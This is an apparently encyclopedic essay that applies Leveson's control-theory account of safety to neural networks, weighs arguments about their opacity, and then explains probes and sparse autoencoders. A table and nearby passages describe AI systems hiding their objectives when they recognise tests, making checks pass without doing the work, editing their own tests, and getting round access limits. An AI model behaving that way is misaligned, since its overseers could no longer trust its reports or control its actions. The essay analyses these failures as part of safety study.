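# Whether any human can hold an adequate process model of a neural network

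## What a process model is, and what it would mean to hold one of a neural network

In system safety engineering, a process model is the picture a controller has of the thing it controls. It covers how that thing works, what state it is in and how that state can change. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a machine. In a person, engineers usually call the picture a mental model. Many accidents happen because the picture is wrong. For example, a captain wrongly believes that a ship's doors are shut, or a computer's memory wrongly holds a value that means "landed", and the controller then does something that would have been safe if the picture had been correct.

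Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. They now drive cars and write software, and people are responsible for keeping them safe. Those people did not design the behaviour part by part, and networks sometimes respond to new situations in ways their makers did not expect. Researchers and engineers therefore disagree about whether a human can have an adequate process model of a neural network. Some think no human can. Others think interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, can supply the model. A third group thinks engineers can do without one as long as they keep the network's behaviour within safe bounds.

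### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives an influential statement of the requirement in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. Older methods of safety engineering treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors, so the remedy is to make the parts more reliable. Leveson objects that in systems full of software, accidents also happen when every part works as designed, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for. In her account, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the people and machines in charge fail to enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay out of a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, give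 the example of two aircraft flying closer together than the separation rules allow. This is a hazard even if they miss each other, and the matching constraint is that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

The handbook teaches STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a way of finding failures of control before they cause harm. The analyst names the losses and hazards, then draws the system as a set of control loops. For each control action, the analyst lists the circumstances in which it would be unsafe and works backwards to find why a controller might take it anyway. One of the most common reasons is that the controller's process model is wrong.

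A control loop has a controller and a controlled process. The controller acts on the process through control actions and receives information about it through feedback. For example, a thermostat switches a heater on, then switches it off when a sensor reports that the temperature has risen. Control loops can also be stacked. In an airliner, the crew control the automation and the automation controls the brakes, so the automation is the controlled process in one loop and the controller in the other. A neural network that drives a car also has both roles, since people control the network and it controls the car.

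Leveson lists four conditions that anyone or anything must meet in order to control a process:

- **Goal.** The controller must have a goal. In STAMP the goal is to enforce the safety constraints.
- **Action.** The controller must be able to affect the state of the process.
- **Observability.** The controller must be able to find out what state the process is in.
- **Model.** The controller must be, or contain, a model of the process.

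The fourth condition resembles the good regulator theorem in cybernetics, though the theorem's relevance to safety is debatable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Roel Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and uses "process model" for all four conditions together. Leveson's narrower usage suits this question better, because a controller can have a clear goal, a working brake and good instruments and still misunderstand what the instruments show.

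### What the model contains and how it goes wrong

According to Leveson, every process model, whether in software or in someone's head, contains the same three sorts of information: the relations that must hold among the system's variables, the current values of those variables, and the ways the process can change state. A simple thermostat needs one or two variables, the current temperature and the target, and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. Air traffic control needs a great many variables and transitions. People higher up in an organisation also need models, but less detailed ones. None of these models describes everything. A thermostat's model leaves out how the heater works inside, but the thermostat still controls the room's temperature well.

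When the model does not match the process, the controller can go wrong in four ways:

1. It gives a command that is unsafe.
2. It fails to give a command that safety requires.
3. It gives the right command too early or too late.
4. It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas hold that an action can be unsafe in only four ways, though they add commands in the wrong order to the third. They also insist that an action is unsafe only in particular contexts, since nobody would build a command into a system if it were always dangerous.

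The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example of the right command at the wrong time. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down when sensors in the legs detected the landing. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Leveson and Thomas explain that the software's written requirements did not mention this noise, and that the programmers had started the routine early to spread the load on the processor. The software probably registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, given to a committee of Congress, reports that extensive tests made premature shutdown the most probable cause. The investigators could not be certain because the spacecraft had sent no data during its descent. If they were right, no component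 broke, since the sensors behaved as such sensors do and the software followed its requirements.

The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* gave an unsafe command when he took the ship out of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. It capsized and 193 people died, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. The court of inquiry found that the inner and outer bow doors were wide open, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). The captain thought they were closed. The chief officer had reported nothing to him, and the company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The company's ferries had sailed with their bow or stern doors open at least five times before, and nobody had told the captains of the other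 ships. So the captain was wrong about the current state of his ship, and he also lacked the general knowledge that ships in this fleet sometimes left port with their doors open.

Sometimes a process model lacks information about how one state leads to another. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which was normally harmless. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, the input switched the autopilot into a mode that set the engines to idle and began a steep descent. He discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact. The logic was fixed and the designers knew it, but the pilot evidently did not know that the aircraft was within the 200-foot range, so he had no reason to expect the switch.

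Leveson and Thomas trace wrong process models to feedback that is false, correct but misread or ignored, late, or never received, and to feedback that the designers did not provide. Misleading feedback can be especially hard to notice. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and saw a signal indicating that it had moved. Leveson explains that the signal showed only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved.

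Leveson says that a person who supervises automation has the further difficulty of needing two process models, one of the physical process and one of the automated controller, and that the automation must work by rules that a person can learn and understand. Dobbe extends this to AI, saying that human controllers need a model of how the AI behaves as well as a model of whatever it is acting on. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson writes that today's operators mostly monitor automation, that they make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the system, and that AI in process control will make such problems worse. The last claim is a prediction, and she gives no evidence for it about neural networks in particular.

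### What a neural network is

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. For a car, the input might be the brightness of each point in a camera image and the output a steering angle. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and in the simplest design each layer computes

h = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the layer, W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple fixed rule, such as "replace every negative number with zero". The result h goes into the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights.

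Nobody chooses these weights by hand. Engineers usually start with random ones, run the network on examples and measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want. Call that error L. A program then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size, and repeats this a very large number of times. The engineers have written the training program, picked the examples and defined the error. They have not written down what the network should do for every input it might meet. Dobbe points out that optimisation of this kind can make an unsafe output less probable but cannot guarantee that it never occurs.

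Neural network development reverses the usual order of engineering. In Leveson's description, the designer of a chemical plant has a model of the plant before it exists. Builders work from that model and trainers use it to teach operators. Problems come later, as the real plant drifts away from the design. The developer of a neural network starts with a good model of the training procedure, but learns most of what there is to know about the network's behaviour after training, by trying it out.

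Requirements raise a related problem. Leveson attributes nearly all serious software accidents of the two decades before her book to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. She adopts the engineer Matthew Jaffe's definition, which counts requirements as complete if they are enough to distinguish the desired program from any undesired one. A set of training examples usually can't do that, because many different settings of the weights give the same answers on the examples and different answers elsewhere. The surprises come from generalisation, which is what a network does on inputs outside its training data.

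It may seem odd that this should be a mystery, since a developer can print out every weight. The weights do settle what the network will do. Given one particular input, anybody with a computer can work through the arithmetic and get the output. The difficulty is to say something about all the inputs that nobody has run yet. For a tiny network this is easy. Let φ be the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and take

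f(x) = φ(x) − φ(x − 1)

A reader can see that the output is zero for negative x, rises steadily as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. These three cases cover every input. But each additional unit can add another bend to the curve, and in a network with many layers, the point where a unit switches on depends on the units in all the earlier layers. A single weight then has no fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the other weights and on the input.

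Leveson borrows the term "organised complexity" from systems theory to describe systems that are too complex to analyse completely and too structured for averages to describe well. Dobbe applies the term to AI systems in their social settings, and it seems to fit the inside of a large network too. A printout of the weights is therefore not a useful summary of them, though one may still exist.

### What would count as adequate

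At least four kinds of people control a network. The developer chooses the data and the training objective, and can retrain the network. The tester examines a finished version and can hold back its release. The deployer decides where the network may run and with what permissions and safeguards. The operator watches it at work and can stop it, correct it or take over. One person may do several of these jobs, but they allow different actions and leave different amounts of time to think, from months for a developer to a second or two for an operator in a driver's seat.

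Leveson accepts that no process model is complete in an absolute sense. She wants models that are "complete enough that no safety constraints are violated" when people use them. This suggests that a process model is adequate if people can use it to tell apart the states that call for different control actions, in time to act, in all conditions of use, and with known error. This criterion is an interpretation of Leveson, not her own definition, but each part of it is based on something in her account.

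The part about telling states apart can be made exact. Let A(s) be the set of control actions that keep the safety constraint when the process is in state s. A controller can afford to lump a group of states G together as long as at least one action is safe in all of them:

⋂ A(s) ≠ ∅, for s in G

If no such action exists, the controller has to know more, so how much the process model must include depends on which actions are available. Leveson mentions that on an aircraft carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. There is little other traffic, so going round again is almost always safe, and the sailor doesn't need to understand the rest of the airspace. At a busy city airport, the same action has brought aircraft dangerously close to others taking off on a crossing runway.

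"In time to act" reflects her point that detection, measurement, diagnosis and response must all be finished before the loss occurs. "All conditions of use" covers cases like that of an F-18 fighter that crashed after it got into an attitude its engineers had assumed was impossible and had written no software to handle. "Known error" is included because controllers work from measurements, which can be wrong. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system calculates from measured altitudes, and its designers can allow a margin only if they know how far off those measurements may be. Similarly, a person who predicts a network correctly nine times out of ten is in a much better position if she knows which predictions are likely to be wrong.

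People run ordinary industrial plants without meeting this standard. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were heating it with ethylbenzene. Leveson reports that both designers and operators believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. So people's process models of conventional plants can also be inadequate, and can become so without anyone noticing. That is a reason to compare networks with real plants rather than ideal ones, but it is hardly a reason to lower the standard, because the model at Moerdijk fell short of it by ruling out the reaction that caused the explosion.

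### Two cases

Two examples make the question concrete. The first is a network that drives a car with no human at the wheel, in a district its owner has mapped in detail. Its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is allowed to run, consists of the mapped streets and limits on things like weather and speed. An operator in a control room can order it to stop. The second is a language-model agent that can change a company's code. A language model is a network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back in. An engineer reviews this agent's work.

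Leveson and Thomas work out what information a controller needs from its responsibilities. If a brake computer must release and reapply the brakes during a skid, it has to detect that the aircraft is skidding, which requires something like wheel-speed readings. The same procedure gives a list of the information needed for each of the two networks.

| Controller | Driving network: states to tell apart | Coding agent: states to tell apart |
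|---|---|---|
| Developer | Errors that more examples would cure; errors that come from a blind sensor or a badly chosen objective | Good conduct that holds in general; good conduct that holds only on tasks like those in training |
| Tester | A version that is safe throughout the district; a version that is safe on the routes tested | Care that carries over to real work; care that appears only when the task looks like a test |
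| Deployer | Conditions inside the operating domain; conditions outside it, such as snow or a new junction | Systems where engineers can undo a bad change; systems where they cannot |
| Operator | The network has registered the obstacle and will brake; it has not, or will not | The agent has done the task; it has only made the checks pass |

Some of these states are facts about the world, such as whether it is snowing, and a person can check them by ordinary means. Others are facts about the network, and these are harder to check. A crash in Florida in May 2016, which Dobbe discusses, shows the difference. A Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Even a driver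 who saw the truck would have needed to know, early enough to brake himself, that the car would not brake in this situation.

The remote operator of the driverless car has the same problem. A screen can show which objects the network has detected, but the operator can't tell from this what the network will do about them. The operator needs to know less because ordering the car to stop is a good response to most kinds of doubt, though it is a bad one when the car is on a railway crossing.

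The engineer who reviews the coding agent has more time and can reverse most changes. She can't reverse the deletion of customer records that nobody had copied, or the publication of a password. Her main feedback is a report that the software's automated tests have passed. This report has the same weakness as the valve signal at Three Mile Island, because tests that run without an error don't guarantee that the code is right. The agent may also be able to edit the tests.

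## The case that no human can hold one

Better instruments would help the operator of the driverless car and the engineer who reviews the coding agent. On the most pessimistic view they would not help enough, because no human can have an adequate process model of a trained network. The argument below combines Leveson's requirement with claims that several philosophers and engineers have made separately.

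1. Whoever keeps a process safe needs an adequate process model of it.
2. If the controller is a person, the model must be small enough for that person to learn and use in time, and it must be right in conditions that nobody has tried.
3. People usually get such a model from a system's design. A trained network comes with no specification of its learned behaviour from which they could derive one.
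4. They can't get one by tracing the network's calculations, because there are too many.
5. They can't get one by watching the network either, because nobody knows in advance how it will generalise to new inputs.
6. So no human can hold an adequate process model of a trained network, and the requirement fails.

The first step is Leveson's, and the second follows from what "adequate" means. Most of the dispute is about the next three, which are claims about networks. People also disagree about what to do if the conclusion is true. One response is to keep networks away from any process that could kill someone. Another is to seek safety without full understanding. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for example, take it as a premise that such understanding is infeasible and try to bound behaviour instead.

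### Too many steps to follow

The claim about tracing has a precedent in the philosophy of computer simulation. A program that simulates the weather performs far more operations than anyone can check. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls this predicament epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether anyone should believe the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

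Both definitions are relative to a knower. A proof may be opaque to a student but clear to her teacher. Studying can remove that kind of opacity, but not essential opacity. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

Large neural networks seem to fit the definition too. A language model with 100 billion weights typically performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word it produces. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. A computer can do this arithmetic quickly, but some questions about a network can be too hard even for a computer. For networks built from the simple units described above, checking whether any input breaks a given rule is NP-complete, which means that with every known method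 the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

But Humphreys's definition concerns knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, and an adequate process model can leave most of them out. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* needed to know whether the bow doors were shut, not how they worked. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a record of every molecule's movements in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence. So a complete trace would not be much use to a controller even if she could read it, because she needs a description at the right level. Humphreys warns that such a description may be hard to find, since in some simulations the large-scale patterns appear only when the program runs, and scientists then have to invent new terms to describe them.

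Other philosophers think opacity involves more than the number of steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow for this reason, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the knower's limitations at all. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", meaning that their internal quantities may stand for aspects of the world that humans are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. This would be a worse problem for a controller than size, because it would affect short descriptions of the network as well as long ones.

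*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes obstacles of principle from obstacles of practice, and notes that a person who could understand a system in principle may still be unable to examine all its weights. The distinction makes no difference to an operator with two seconds to act, but it matters to a researcher because better tools can remove a practical obstacle.

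### Accuracy against simplicity

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that the obstacle is one of principle, at least for advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that no explanation of certain decisions can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions if an AI provided it.

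He gives the example of a network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. The bank could tell an applicant the two facts that counted most, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Or it could report all hundred facts and all the weights, but that would only give the applicant a copy of the network.

Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the network, and no method can shorten every string without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so a method that shortened them all would give at least two the same abbreviation. This is correct, but it proves only that some strings can't be shortened, not that trained networks are among them. A network that has picked up regularities from its data is unlikely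 to resemble a random string.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the trade-off more exactly. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. If f is the network and g is a proposed explanation of it, then

if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is some input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

where c is a constant that does not depend on the network. The proof takes a few lines. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, and then f would not have needed a longer one. Any explanation that is much simpler than the network is therefore wrong somewhere.

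A controller can rely on a simple model if its errors never change what she does. Take the tiny network from the previous section, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Suppose someone describes it as a switch that is off up to x = ½ and on after that. The description is wrong for every x between 0 and 1, but if the controller has to act only when the output is above ½, it gives her the right answer every time. Rao's theorem establishes that a simple model has errors, but not how many there are or whether any of them would change a control action. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to hold only in a limited region of inputs, which could help anyone who can keep a network inside an operating domain.

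Yampolskiy's other main argument is that people would not be intelligent enough to understand a superintelligent AI. Adults who tell a five-year-old where babies come from leave out DNA because the child could not follow an accurate account. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligent AI and the cleverest human to be at least as wide, so people would get a simplification or a lie, and he adds that the AI could make its lies very believable. Better summaries would not solve this problem, because the ideas would be too hard to follow however few there were. Still, a five-year-old can predict quite a lot of what her parents will do without understanding their reasons, though few people would consider that enough for her to supervise them.

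He also maps an AI's decisions onto mathematical conjectures and infers from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some decisions have no explanation. This argument is weak because he concedes that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about.

Yampolskiy's argument concerns a superintelligent system that acts in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that narrow systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable and comprehensible, and he describes a spectrum between the extremes. The driving network falls somewhere in the middle. The coding agent is closer to the superintelligent end, and gets closer with each more capable model. His argument is therefore a reason to expect the problem to get worse, but it doesn't establish that nobody can have an adequate model of a network that keeps a car in its lane.

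### No specification to work from

Engineers who certify safety-critical software normally expect to look inside it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) observes that the methods in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Engineers could use statistical methods instead, but their use for such software is controversial.

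Ladkin was commenting on a technical report by two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on AI in safety systems. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge about some domain, and an algorithm, which uses that knowledge. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle and calls this kind of component an "oracular subsystem". The rest of the system queries it and acts on the answer. One example would be a network that reads medical scans and marks suspicious areas. Ladkin proposes that engineers ask whether an oracle is accurate, meaning its answers match the world, and whether it is traceable, meaning it can supply on request a chain of reasoning that justifies them. A deep network may have both properties, one or neither.

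An inaccurate oracle can be dangerous even when its sensors work. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the system had sensed her but kept changing its classification of her during the five seconds before the collision.

Some networks issue commands themselves, so they are not oracles. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. Ladkin says the standards bodies' scheme does not fit such a system, because the scheme assumes that there is conventional software between the network and the world. A network that steers a car raises the same difficulty.

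Ladkin does not conclude from this that safety is impossible. For a network that acts as a controller, he asks for accuracy on all inputs in its operational envelope. For an oracle, he asks for accuracy on the questions the rest of the system will put to it. These requirements are demanding, but an engineer might show that a network meets them without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Ladkin leaves large language models out of his discussion. Listing the questions in advance would be much harder for a coding agent.

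Could developers use their knowledge of the training process as a substitute for a specification? They have complete access to it, after all. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that access is enough. They define pragmatic understanding as the ability to foresee the general character of what a system will do without exact calculation, and to steer it accordingly. In their view even experts often lack this for the training of neural networks, for three reasons:

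- **Starting weights.** Engineers draw the first weights at random from some distribution. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a change to a single parameter of that distribution decided whether a network learned its task or failed to learn at all.
- **Feedback.** The size of each adjustment to a weight depends on the current values of the other weights, so a change to one affects what happens to the rest. This makes it very hard to derive useful equations for the course of training.
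- **Data.** In another experiment, a change to one training image, too small for a person to see, reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had chosen the change to cause as much trouble as possible, so it shows how much *can* depend on one image and not how much usually does.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn. But their conclusion is about the course of training, and a developer who could not have predicted which network training would produce may still be able to study the finished network.

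### How a controller's picture of an AI goes wrong

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's framework to a human who controls a system containing an AI, and describes six ways that person's process model can fail. The last column of the table applies these to the driving network and the coding agent.

| Failure | What the controller believes | What is true | Example |
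|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective set | Training rewarded what the developers wanted | It rewarded something that only resembles this | An agent learns to pass tests, not to write correct code |
| Different objective learned | The network pursues the objective used in training | It learned another one that gave the same results there | A car learns to follow the vehicle ahead, not to obey the lights |
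| Deception | Good test results show that the AI is aligned with its developers' aims | The AI recognises tests and hides its real objective | An agent takes care only when a task looks like a test |
| Capability underestimated | The safeguards are strong enough | The AI can do more than its tests showed | An agent finds a way round the limits on its access |
| Capability overestimated | The AI can do the job | It cannot | A car fails to understand a police officer's hand signals |
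| Unnoticed change in conditions | Conditions still resemble those in training | They have changed, and the AI generalises badly | The city introduces a new kind of road marking |

In the two failures about objectives and the one about deception, the tests before release give the same results whether the controller's belief is true or false. A tester who can't tell whether an agent behaves well in general or only in tests needs an action that is safe in both cases. Usually she has one, since she can refuse to release the agent. But Barrett and colleagues also describe organisations that see the need to take an AI offline and are unwilling to, because they have come to depend on it.

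Barrett and colleagues offer these scenarios for analysts to consider and do not estimate how often any of them occurs. The scenarios cover only the period when a system is in operation, and the paper leaves open whether its framework would work for AI much more capable than today's. The list does show that a controller can be badly wrong about a network while all her feedback looks normal. It does not show that an adequate model is impossible, since in each case the controller could have had a true belief instead.

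Barrett and colleagues also point out that a controller can react to what a process has done only if she gets feedback in time. If the process is much faster than she is, she must act on a prediction of what it will do, and they expect her predictions of a fast and complex AI to be poor. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a remote operator might need to notice a problem and press a button. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the operator must have known beforehand that the car would not brake. A coding agent may likewise have run many commands before its reviewer has read the first. Unlike the car's operator, who can't pause the traffic, the reviewer can restore her ability to react by making the agent wait for approval, though this makes the agent much less useful.

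### Whether size rules out a simpler model

A small model can work even when a system has a large number of parts. A thermostat controls the temperature of an office even though every cubic metre of the air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the question using cellular automata, where they could check every answer. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns so complicated that running every step appears to be the quickest way to find out what will happen, a property called computational irreducibility.

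Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse versions of these systems. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with a single symbol, and searched for a new rule that would predict the symbols correctly. If F is the original rule, G the coarse one and C the step that turns blocks into symbols, then they required

C(Fᴺᵗ(a)) = Gᵗ(C(a))

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. In words, running the detailed system and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the coarse system. They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule under which solid stretches of 1s shrink from both ends.

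The result refutes the inference from "nobody can trace this" to "nobody can predict anything about it", but it is less reassuring about neural networks. Rule 110 can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible. In the predictable version they found for it, every symbol turns to 0 after one step and stays there. That prediction is correct but useless, so a coarse model may exist and still not answer the controller's question. Israeli and Goldenfeld also limit their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, whereas a network has billions of different weights. The thermostat works because air molecules are interchangeable and people care about their average. The parts of a network are not interchangeable, which is why Leveson's "organised complexity" seemed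 to describe it.

### Leveson's reply to an earlier version

Safety engineers debated a similar question before neural networks became the issue. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, held that many modern systems are "intractable", meaning that people only partly know how they work, descriptions of them are elaborate, and they change before anyone can finish describing them. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects this for engineered systems. She argues that the principles on which cars and aircraft work are known because people design them. She adds that the amount of detail belongs to the description rather than the system, since the same system can be described in more or less detail. She also argues that engineered systems do not change faster than people can describe them.

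Her point about detail applies to networks as much as to aircraft. Her point about change mostly does too, because developers usually keep a network's weights fixed between releases. But her main reason is that somebody designed the system, which isn't true of the particular way a trained network distinguishes a pedestrian from a shadow.

Leveson also says that if Hollnagel were right about a safety-critical system, the last thing she would want is to ask a human to operate it. If the engineers who designed the system can't understand it, an operator has little chance of reacting correctly when something unexpected happens. This remark supports the pessimist in the case of a network whose developers do not understand its behaviour.

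### The premises that need evidence

The premise about specifications holds. Developers may write down how they want a network to behave, but that describes the behaviour they intend, not the behaviour that training produced. The premise about tracing is also true of any large network, but it rules out only one way of getting a model. The premise about generalisation is too strong, because people do know something about how networks respond to new inputs. How much they know, and whether they can tell when their predictions will fail, need to be measured.

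Even if all three were fully true, the conclusion would not follow, because someone might study the finished network and find a description that is short enough for a person to hold and still preserves the differences that matter for control. The pessimist has to add that no such description exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one thing that would make this true, "alien concepts" that affect what a network computes but that humans fundamentally cannot understand. It contrasts this possibility with a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people could understand such systems given enough time, concise explanations and suitable tools. Neither position follows from a network's size or how engineers train it.

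The first two premises are also open to challenge. Control may not always require a model of the process, and if the deployer can prevent most new conditions from arising, the model has to be right in fewer of them.

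## The case that interpretability can supply one

People who are hopeful about interpretability think that a usable description of a trained network exists and that researchers can find it by looking inside. They agree that nobody has it yet. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, writes on its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. The team regards this as a gap that research can close.

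The best-known statement of this view comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei accepts much of the pessimist's account, and quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who started one of the first systematic efforts to study the inner workings of networks, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". But Amodei thinks researchers can examine them once they are grown. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scanner, which would check a finished model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to deceive people. In April 2025 he expected one within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

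The optimists' main argument is that an engineer can record every number inside a network while it runs, run the same input again, change one number and see what happens to the output. Nobody can do that to a living brain. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" and infers that they should be easier to understand than living things. "Designed" is too strong for the learned weights, as Olah acknowledges, and a coding agent that reads files from the internet is hardly a closed system. Engineers do have this access to the network's internals, though, and Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, hopes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* to use it as programmers use a debugger, to trace problems to their causes and edit them out.

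In Leveson's terms, this access gives a controller observability but not a model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network with great precision and still not understand it. An engineer in this position can read a vast number of internal values accurately without knowing what any of them represent.

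Most attempts to add the labels belong to mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines this as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts people can understand. The methods differ in which part of a process model they supply: relations, current values or ways of changing.

### Finding the variables and their current values

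A network's activations are the numbers its layers pass on. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with every input, so they are the network's current state.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from the activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the driving network has registered a pedestrian. She collects several thousand camera images, labels each one according to whether it shows a pedestrian, runs them through the network and saves the activations h from one layer. She then fits

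p = σ(v · h + c)

where v has one number for each activation, c is an offset and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only v and c and leaves the network alone. If the layer had two activations, with v = (3, −2) and c = −1, then h = (1, 0) would give p ≈ 0.88, or "probably a pedestrian", and h = (0, 1) would give p ≈ 0.05. Once she has fitted it, the probe can run alongside the network at little cost. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

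A probe gives the current value of one variable but doesn't establish that the network uses it. If later layers don't use it, the remote operator would see "pedestrian registered" while the car drove on. The valve signal at Three Mile Island had a similar fault.

A probe also measures only what somebody thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders can find variables that nobody named in advance. Researchers turned to them because single activations were hard to interpret, often responding to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a pattern across many of them.

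A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents three conditions, with these patterns:

- snow = (1, 0)
- night = (−0.5, 0.87)
- roadworks = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first activation is −1, this could mean two units of night or two units of roadworks, so an engineer can't interpret it alone. If both activations together are (−1, 1.74), they could come from two units of night, or from three units of night with one of snow and one of roadworks, because one unit of all three together adds up to zero. The first account is simpler, and an autoencoder is a way of finding such accounts automatically.

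The autoencoder is a second network. It takes the activations h, computes a strength f for each of a long list of features, and tries to rebuild h from the features' patterns d:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The strengths can't be negative. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. In the example, the simple account has a total strength of 2 and the other 5, so training favours the simple one. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent". He reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a single model, so the company uses another AI to help name them.

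Autoencoders would therefore supply a list of variables as well as their current values.

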